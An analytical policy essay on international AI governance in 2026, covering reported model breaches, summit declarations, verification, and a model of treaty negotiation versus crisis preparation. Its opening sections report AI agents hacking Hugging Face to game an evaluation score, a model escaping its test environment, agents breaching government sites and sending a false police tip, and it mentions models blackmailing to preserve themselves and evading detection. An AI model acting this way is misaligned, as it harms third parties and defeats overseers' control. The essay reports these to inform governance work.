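In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, reported that someone had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI said that its unreleased models had broken in during a test of their hacking ability, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). Hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had coordinated on a message board and hacked Hugging Face to get a better score on the test. Within ten days Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, disclosed that its models had breached three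 organisations (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*).

Further disclosures in September revealed that OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users, breached an Australian government website and tried to hack others. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported that the companies and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of cases in which models had acted in ways that evaluators would consider problematic. Most of these cases had caused no known harm.

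That total reflects the amount of testing as much as the danger. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where it could not finish the task otherwise. At that rate, ten thousand runs would produce 150 attempts and a million would produce 15,000, though the model would be equally dangerous in both cases. The Hugging Face breach is stronger evidence because it had a real victim.

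On 9 October Anthropic reported further unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In one case a model sent a false tip about unsolved murders to the Philadelphia police.

The companies themselves responded fastest. By 26 September OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models until it was confident in its safeguards, and in October Anthropic cut off its internal evaluations from the live internet. No agreement required either step, and each company can decide when to reverse its own.

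On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked companies to "pace the frontier", meaning to coordinate a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI publicly supported him (AFP, *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI*, 2026). A company willing to slow down has good reason to want its rivals to do the same, as Hoechst did when it asked Germany to push for European limits on CFCs.

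### Leaders who cited the breaches

On 21 September the leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They wrote that capable AI systems had recently been evading test safeguards and "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". The leaders gave these breaches as a reason for their appeal, which is the clearest evidence that the breaches affected diplomacy. They asked for mandatory testing before release and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Neither the United States nor China signed, and the appeal doesn't commit its signatories to anything.

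Two days later the UN Security Council held a high-level meeting on AI. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, told the council that some companies' systems had acted against instructions and tried to evade detection, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Altman asked for common standards and fast incident reporting, and Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

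### The United States and China

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, held one round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. The talks did not cover American controls on chip exports (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Xi was in Washington that week, and by 26 September both sides had announced an incident channel and a regular dialogue. The Associated Press reported that the summit ended without major breakthroughs (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

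*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are almost identical, except that the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Both are non-binding and only a few sentences long, whereas the 1963 memorandum on the Washington–Moscow hotline was binding and specified the cable route and the teleprinters. In mid-November the public still did not know who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

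Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. A Caixin commentary published on 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the next round of the dialogue as scheduled for that month.

The breaches probably explain why the leaders chose an incident channel, but not why they met, since Trump had already announced in November 2025 that Xi would visit. Leaders usually want something to announce at a summit, and a promise to call each other is easy to make. Chatham House had judged that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty, and that China can't accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained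 model. The channel doesn't disprove that judgement, because it requires neither government to give way on these points.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is a domestic pledge rather than an international agreement. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page text that asks each company for four layers of checks, including some by outside evaluators and by the company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means it is voluntary.

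Basu presents the Accord as Washington's response to that year's safety failures, and the timing fits. But Trump presented it as proof that the industry could police itself. He had also said during Xi's visit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

According to Reuters, on 3 December the White House set a deadline of 31 December for the companies to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, and a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for their internal controls. The auditors will therefore start work before anyone has settled what they should check.

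The breaches quickly produced a commitment in the United States, but that commitment may have made a law less urgent. Trump's adviser David Sacks said after the signing that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, whereas Amodei called the Accord only "a start". The Accord mentions possible future laws or regulations, so it doesn't rule out something stronger.

### The Paris Call

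President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, most of them by video. The meeting produced the non-binding Paris Call. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine governments (Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face. Bessent took part, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

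The signatories committed to better sharing of information about "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and cited the September appeal and the Security Council meeting, so the breaches had at least an indirect influence, although the signatories named none in particular. They also built on older material, including the voluntary safety commitments companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

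Some of the promises are specific. Developers are to have ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. This matters because the models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. But the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate". CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call lacks teeth.

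Only five of the 20 countries behind the September appeal signed in Paris. Governments may find it easier to ask others to act than to make promises themselves, although the low number may only reflect who was invited.

### Two calls for something larger

On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. A week later Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. No government has yet promised anything under either proposal.

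Burnham justified the proposal by warning that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. He made it when he did mostly because Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027. Three weeks before the speech, on the day of the Paris meeting, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported that London wanted to take international AI norms to the G20. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so the proposal may delay binding rules in Britain.

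### Cyberattacks and broken cryptography

Governments have mostly responded to AI-enabled cyberattacks with national advice. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in these attacks since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to better ones. It said that the attacks were faster and cheaper but not of a new kind, and that ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all the ones it had seen. On 5 December the FBI warned that such campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

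These attacks can't have caused the September appeal or the US-China channel, because both came when the rise was only beginning. They may have contributed to the Paris Call's emphasis on cyber misuse, but governments had been discussing that danger for years.

Also on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods, and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Both companies now plan to switch to newer, unaffected standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had planned.

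The public dates are misleading here because the companies told the government about the discovery before they announced it. On 2 December, three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up the same switch. The discovery almost certainly prompted that advice.

So far, the discovery has changed national guidance and the two companies' plans. American officials briefed Britain, whose cyber agency confirmed the finding, but this was ordinary cooperation between allies. A flaw in widely used cryptography endangers Chinese banks as well as American ones, but sharing such a finding with China would be harder because it is also valuable to spies. Public information about the US-China channel does not make clear whether a discovery like this counts as an incident.

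### Which commitments bind anyone

The table compares the main commitments with two sets of binding rules.

| Commitment | Who made it | Binding? | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's chatbot rules, 2023 | China, for services offered to its public | Yes | Chinese regulators | Suspension of the service |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | No | Nobody | None |
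| EU AI Act, 2024 | The EU, for companies that sell there | Yes | European Commission, for general-purpose models | Fines of up to 3% of world turnover for their developers |
| US-China incident channel, 2026 | Two governments | No | Nobody | None |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Six companies and the US government | No | Auditors hired by the companies | None |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies | No | Independent evaluators, "where appropriate" | None |

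The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, a binding treaty, opened for signature in September 2024 and needs five ratifications to take effect. It lets each government choose how to apply the treaty's principles to companies, exempts national security and has no penalties.

The EU AI Act comes closest to an enforceable international rule, since it applies in 27 countries and foreign companies must obey it to sell there. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the European Commission, whose power to fine them was due to begin in August 2026. It is less clear whether they must report incidents involving unreleased models. Chatham House points out that the code of practice that helps companies comply is non-binding, and that France and Germany lobbied to weaken the Act's rules on these models.

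The Act's effect on developers is hard to measure because the companies that signed the code may be the ones that were already inclined to follow it. Most major companies signed, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published safety frameworks before the code existed, and Meta refused to sign. The Paris Call's effect is hard to measure for the same reason, since OpenAI and Anthropic were already letting outsiders test some of their models.

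The clearest case of a rule changing a developer's behaviour came in March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, age checks and a way for people to object to their data being used in training. The authority was enforcing a binding EU law from 2016, which predates ChatGPT. The changes concerned privacy and did little about the dangers that worried the leaders at Bletchley.

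No international commitment on advanced AI has yet had an effect as clear as that. The Accord may be the first, because it sets deadlines. Anthropic had already commissioned an outside organisation to examine its models' behaviour, so an auditor there would be weak evidence that the Accord had changed anything. The evidence would be stronger if a company that had never let outsiders see its unreleased models did so by 31 December, or if any of the six companies held back a model because of what an auditor found.

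## How should AI strategy divide effort between negotiating now and preparing for events?

Governments have not yet agreed on any binding international limit on the most advanced AI models. People who want one can divide their limited time and money between negotiating a treaty now and preparing for an accident or crisis that might make governments more willing to accept one.

### Four positions

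Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, want governments to act soon. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), contains the full text of a binding treaty that the United States and China would lead. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to build it safely.

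The treaty would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had used by early 2025. Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in monitored buildings. Members would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. They could punish violators with sanctions and, as a last resort, disrupt their AI projects.

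Scher and colleagues argue against waiting because nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous model. If governments stop too late, they will have to control how people use existing models as well as how companies train new ones, which requires far more intrusive checks. Chips also spread to more owners each year, and governments may start building secret data centres.

They admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, so they outline a staged path. It starts with a joint American and Chinese declaration, secure communication channels and confidential exchanges of information, and it limits training only in the third stage. In practice, negotiating now would mostly mean seeking shallow agreements that might later lead to a deep one.

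Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for Chatham House in March 2026, think binding coordination on the most advanced AI is close to impossible until a crisis makes inaction too damaging. They cite the rivalry between Washington and Beijing and the gap between industry and regulatory spending. Analysts expected the largest cloud companies to invest $527 billion in 2026, while the EU set aside €1 billion to enforce its AI Act. They want governments to draft agreements in advance and give technical institutes a formal role in emergencies. They call this "second-best" because they would prefer governments to agree before anything goes wrong.

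Another position is to prepare for warning shots (events that make a larger future danger vivid) without counting on them. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an older view, associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, that such preparation is nearly pointless because, if AI improved fast enough, the evidence would arrive too late to act on. The essay describes this view as less convincing now that companies improve models in many steps and the models are good at some tasks and poor at others. Elmore (2025), however, in *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, criticises campaigners who hope that a disaster will win the argument for them. She thinks an accident will confuse the public unless someone has already explained how it relates to the larger danger.

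The last position concerns where to put additional effort. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) accepts that preventing a catastrophe is still worth more than coping with one, but thinks the next hour or dollar may do more good if it goes into coordinating a response, because most existing work already goes into prevention. Even very good prevention sometimes fails. If safeguards have an independent 99% chance of stopping each of 100 dangerous incidents, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

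These positions overlap. Scher and colleagues also want a text ready for when leaders decide to act. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for a halt to superintelligence, urges people to mobilise now so that they can use any warning shots that come. Mengesha compares prevention with response, which is a different choice from negotiating or preparing for a crisis, because a treaty is a form of prevention. The positions differ mostly on how likely governments are to accept a serious agreement without a shock, and how likely a useful shock is to come in time.

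### A simple model

Suppose a group puts a share *x* of its effort into negotiation and the rest, 1 − *x*, into preparing for an event. Let *a*(*x*) be the chance that governments reach an agreement without an event, and *w* the chance that a usable event happens in time. Let *r*(1 − *x*) be the chance that preparation turns such an event into an agreement. If both routes reduce risk equally, the value of a plan is the total chance of getting an agreement:

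value = *a*(*x*) + (1 − *a*(*x*)) · *w* · *r*(1 − *x*)

This example uses invented functions, *a* = 0.1√*x* and *r* = 0.6√(1 − *x*). Putting all effort into negotiation would give a 10% chance of an agreement, and putting it all into preparation would give a 60% chance of using an event well. The square roots make returns diminish, so a quarter of the effort produces half of the effect.

| Share of effort on negotiation | Chance of agreement if *w* = 0.4 | Chance of agreement if *w* = 0.1 |
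|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 25.2% | 8.7% |
| 0.50 | 22.8% | 11.0% |
| 0.76 | 19.5% | 11.4% |

The best share of effort for negotiation is about 10% if the chance of a usable event, *w*, is 40%, and about 76% if *w* is 10%. An even split is best when *w* is one in six, because the expected gain from preparation (0.6 × 1/6) then equals the 0.1 that negotiation can achieve.

Nobody knows *w*, and it can't be estimated from the history of crises and treaties because nobody has counted the crises that led to nothing. So it matters how much a wrong guess lowers the chance of an agreement. Planning for *w* = 0.4 when the true value is 0.1 gives an 8.7% chance instead of 11.4%. Planning for 0.1 when the true value is 0.4 gives 19.5% instead of 25.2%. Splitting effort evenly lowers the chance by at most 2.4 percentage points in either case, so it is a reasonable choice for someone with no idea which value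 is right. Someone who thinks the two values are equally likely should put about 27% of their effort into negotiation.

### What the model leaves out

*w* is easy to overestimate, because it covers only bad events that come early enough and that people can see were caused by AI. If a serious accident has an 80% chance of happening, half of such accidents come early enough, and half of those have a clear cause, then *w* is only 0.2.

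Expecting very fast progress is not enough to favour either negotiation or preparation, because a short window leaves less time both for usable events to occur and for talks. The best division of effort depends on which route the lack of time weakens more. If usable events came at random about once in ten years, the chance of at least one would be 39% over five years and 10% over one, close to the two values in the table. With the lower value, the best share for negotiation at *w* = 0.1 is about 0.76 if the most that negotiation can achieve stays at 10%, but about 0.14 if that also falls to 2.5%.

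In the model, later events also stop mattering once governments have an agreement, but most agreements solve only part of a problem. The Chemical Weapons Convention did not end Syria's programme, but it meant experienced inspectors were available when Assad fell. A weak AI treaty with a small inspectorate might likewise leave most of the risk in place and still make governments much more likely to use the next crisis well. If it raised the chance of using an event well from 30% to 60%, at *w* = 0.4 it would add 12 points, more than negotiation could achieve by itself in the table. An agreement can also have the opposite effect, for example if a voluntary pledge persuades legislators that they don't need to act.

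The model also leaves out any deaths the event itself may cause. Preventing an accident is worth doing even if the accident would have led to a treaty. A strategy would be indefensible if it left a known danger in place because the resulting accident would be instructive.

The most important omission is work that helps on both routes. If half of all effort counts in full towards both negotiation and preparation, and the other half goes wherever it does most good, the chance of an agreement rises from 25% to 29% at *w* = 0.4, and from 11% to 14% at *w* = 0.1. Shared work is therefore a good place to start, since its value depends less on guessing *w* correctly.

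### Work that serves both routes

**Draft treaty text** gives negotiators something to amend and saves time if a crisis makes them want an agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the phase-down of HFCs, the greenhouse gases that replaced CFCs. The United States had led work on a full draft amendment to the Montreal Protocol years before governments adopted one in Kigali in 2016. No disaster prompted that decision, so a draft can also be useful without a crisis.

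National laws follow a similar pattern, according to *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a 2026 Substack essay by gabsherm. In the 2008 financial crisis, Congress built its bank rescue largely around a three-page proposal that the US Treasury had drafted months earlier. After hackers broke into government networks through SolarWinds software, Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks that drew heavily on recommendations a commission had published nine months before the hack became public. Officials had also prepared most of the 1991 US nuclear cuts in advance.

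Researchers have already drafted AI treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development two years before Scher and colleagues published their text, but governments have not bargained over either. By contrast, IAEA member states already knew and used the guidelines that helped the agency produce two treaties after Chernobyl. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to settle the main obligations before a crisis and write the text in modules, so that they can adopt the parts that fit. A short module on reporting accidents could be ready long before a general limit on training.

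**Verification methods** matter to negotiators because a government will hesitate to make a promise if it cannot check its rival's. They matter even more after a crisis, when there will be no time to invent them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys methods such as chip tracking, on-site inspections and export controls, but it covers only whether they are technically feasible, not whether governments and companies would accept them.

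Some verification methods resemble nuclear inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a register of chips to the IAEA's accounts of nuclear material, and monitoring a building's electricity use to taking environmental samples. The hardest problem is finding what a country has not declared, and the same gap in inspections let Iraq hide its nuclear programme in the 1980s. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record what goes in and out of a known group of chips, but it does not cover finding undeclared ones.

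**Technical institutes with emergency powers** could test models for negotiators and advise them on which limits make sense. After an accident, they could find out what happened and tell companies what to switch off. Britain's cybersecurity centre was new when WannaCry struck in 2017, and Wilkinson and colleagues say its technical reputation let it lead the response. They want the AI institutes to have formal duties in a crisis, with powers that take effect under conditions set in advance and remain subject to courts and parliaments.

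In a pilot study, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) imagined a range of crises involving biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and extreme concentrations of power, and rated how useful different government abilities would be in each. Their results suggest that in most cases a government could not use an ability in time unless it had prepared beforehand.

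Mobilising the right agencies and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top by almost every method. The exception counted only abilities that would decide the outcome. Mobilising agencies met that standard in 4% of the scenarios, compared with 32% for restricting a model's deployment. Coordination seems to help in many crises but to decide the outcome of few. The researchers rightly treat these rankings as tentative, because they rated only 13 of 65 abilities and did the rating themselves.

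**Incident reporting** would give negotiators evidence about how often models misbehave and help investigators establish the cause of an accident before rumours spread. Companies hold most of this information, and the public learned of the breaches of 2026 largely because the companies disclosed them. Reporting is also a modest first commitment, since it doesn't require any company to stop building anything. AI has no scale as settled as the IAEA's standard categories for nuclear incidents, which Mengesha notes let governments interpret an accident quickly without first arguing about terms.

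He also proposes a register in which companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file in advance what they would do in particular scenarios. One reason is that uncertainty discourages cooperation. In experiments where players could pay to avert an imaginary climate disaster, contributions collapsed when nobody knew how much warming would trigger it. Each player expected the others to hold back. A register could reduce doubt about what others will do, though only if companies filed honest plans.

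**Back channels** let officials test an offer without committing to it publicly. In a crisis, one government can use them to tell another that a runaway program is an accident, not an attack. The channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 could serve these purposes if both sides staffed it and held exercises. Back channels depend on trust between individual officials, which takes years to build and can be lost when one of them changes jobs.

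### How an event could fail to help

A series of small accidents may teach people to accept them. Obsolete's *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know*, a 2026 article, lists events that people have already called warning shots, including the hostile "Sydney" persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, experiments in which models used blackmail to preserve themselves, and an Anthropic model with superhuman hacking skills. None of these led to a binding international limit. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that an event has to be sudden and unexpected to change minds. Police use of drones to drop tear gas, for example, caused regional outrage in 2018 and 2024 but no lasting response.

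Normalisation is more likely if hospitals and banks already rely on the model that failed, because their managers will want a quick repair and governments will hesitate to order a shutdown. It is not inevitable, since the breaches of 2026 prompted an appeal by 20 leaders. A clear threshold may help people notice gradual change. In experiments with climate graphs, people saw a bigger change when researchers showed whether a lake had frozen each winter than when they showed the temperatures. A regular public report on whether models had crossed a few fixed lines could have a similar effect.

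It may also be unclear that AI caused the harm. Wilkinson and colleagues regard COVID-19 as an example of what to avoid, partly because governments argued about the virus's origin and blamed each other. An AI-assisted pandemic could be even harder to trace, because a virus carries no sign that its maker consulted a chatbot. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* points out that the chatbot's company might not have kept the conversation, or might hide it. A careful attacker could also spread the work across several accounts and models.

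AI-assisted cyberattacks should be easier to identify, for instance because the attacker changes code faster than a person could. But when the essay appeared, nobody had confirmed whether AI contributed to the July 2026 attack that disrupted water utilities in Minnesota. Preparing rules on keeping records and agreements between countries to investigate jointly can help with attribution, but much less if the culprit used an open model on private computers.

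People may respond to an event by wanting more AI. Hospitals would use AI to develop vaccines in a pandemic, and after a cyberattack the obvious defence would be better AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a related argument using a model of a winner-takes-all race in which a disaster hurts the leader and the follower alike. Learning that a disaster would be worse than expected therefore does not change how much each gains by being first.

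A warning shot can even make the race faster. Suppose each of two rivals thinks that its own system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and that the other's has a 20% chance (invented figures). If a disaster would do 50 points of harm, each believes that winning the race avoids 5 points of expected harm. If a warning shot raises the estimated harm to 200 points, winning avoids 20, and both have more reason to hurry. The argument depends on each side trusting itself more than its rival, which seems realistic. It also assumes that the rules of the race stay the same, and the paper accepts that an event could matter if it led governments to impose liability on developers. Prepared policies are therefore more important, because the shock alone would not slow anyone.

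Governments may also adopt bad rules in a hurry. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, surveillance proposals that had been waiting for political support became the core of the USA PATRIOT Act within weeks. Haste therefore favors groups that already have a text ready. The AI industry is well placed to be one of them, with more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists in the United States by gabsherm's count. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that countries left out of the talks may have rules imposed on them, as happened to many poorer countries after the 2008 financial crisis.

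If agreements made in a crisis are only half as good as those made calmly, the second term of the model halves. At *w* = 0.4, the best share for negotiation then rises from about 0.10 to about 0.4. Drafters can improve crisis agreements by writing expiry dates, reviews and appeals into the text before a crisis. But they can also prepare for the wrong crisis. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's list of national risks from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not allow for a virus that spreads through people without symptoms, as COVID-19 did. Building abilities that are useful in many kinds of crisis is safer than making a detailed plan for one.

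Rapid AI progress may leave no time to act after an event. Scher and colleagues think that a halt must come before companies train dangerous models, but the first clear evidence of danger might be such a model. A severe disaster could also leave governments no time for AI policy while companies continued training. These are strong reasons not to rely on events, and they are why *Warning shots for AI existential risk* concludes that policymakers should act now. They are weaker reasons to neglect preparation, which will matter a great deal if events do leave time to act. Even if they don't, the treaty text and verification methods will have helped the negotiations.

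Finally, people who expect a crisis may do less to prevent one. A minister could postpone an unpopular law until an accident makes it popular, and campaigners could save their money for that moment. Preparing for a crisis doesn't require such delays, but it competes with prevention for staff and budgets. Mengesha's claim that extra effort does the most good in preparedness would also stop being true once enough people acted on it. It is probably safest to fund crisis planning without taking money from safety tests or inspections, and to review the split each year.

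### Where AI differs from earlier cases

Governments owned the nuclear weapons they gave up, so Bush and Gorbachev could withdraw theirs in 1991 on their own authority. Private companies build nearly all the most advanced American AI models, so a president who wanted to match a Chinese pause would have to persuade those companies or compel them by law. An agreement to stop developing advanced models would threaten OpenAI and Anthropic themselves because these models are their main business, whereas CFCs were a small part of DuPont's. It helps that few companies build such models and that some of their leaders have publicly asked for a coordinated slowdown.

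Restraint is also harder to verify in AI. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how experts solved the problem with a device that measured neutrons from the warheads. No comparable instrument can measure whether a model will do something harmful. Governments can count chips, however. Scher and colleagues think this makes their treaty practical, since training an advanced model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a few suppliers. In that respect, AI is easier to check than germ weapons.

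The other difference is speed, which can weaken an agreement even while everyone complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, with the follower six months behind the leader. If the follower cheats at the start, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position, because it can no longer copy new advances. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. If the follower cheated after a year, it would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years only 5.7.

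The leader has to discover the cheating within that time. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its rival does not find out in time, and 1.0 if it does. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of getting caught is at least

(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32%.

When the catch-up time is shorter, inspectors must look harder to reach 32%, which costs more. Each country gains only 1.5 points from the pause compared with a race, so it won't accept monitoring that costs more than that. At the monitoring cost Gan assumes, the pause holds only while a cheat needs at least 6.9 months to catch up, which is until month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, the pause can last until month 31.8. If it costs twice as much, the pause isn't worth agreeing to. For comparison, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting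 group, has proposed a five-year pause by the US and China.

The payoffs and growth rates are illustrative, so the exact months matter little. Gan also counts a cheater as successful once it passes the paused leader, even though in the same example the leader could wait out a 36-month pause and still be the first to build the most advanced AI. The time limit would be looser if only that final result mattered. But the model leaves out the danger that inspectors will learn military secrets, which would make governments less willing to accept monitoring. Whatever the numbers, the time to respond seems to shrink as computing power grows, which makes early work on cheaper verification more valuable.

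Rapid technical progress can also make a treaty drafted for a future crisis out of date. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of given ability falls threefold each year. If that continued, a model that took 10²⁴ operations to train in 2025 would take about 4 × 10²¹ in 2030. That is less than half the level at which their draft treaty begins to monitor training, so a government that adopted the draft unchanged in 2030 would not be monitoring the training of such models.
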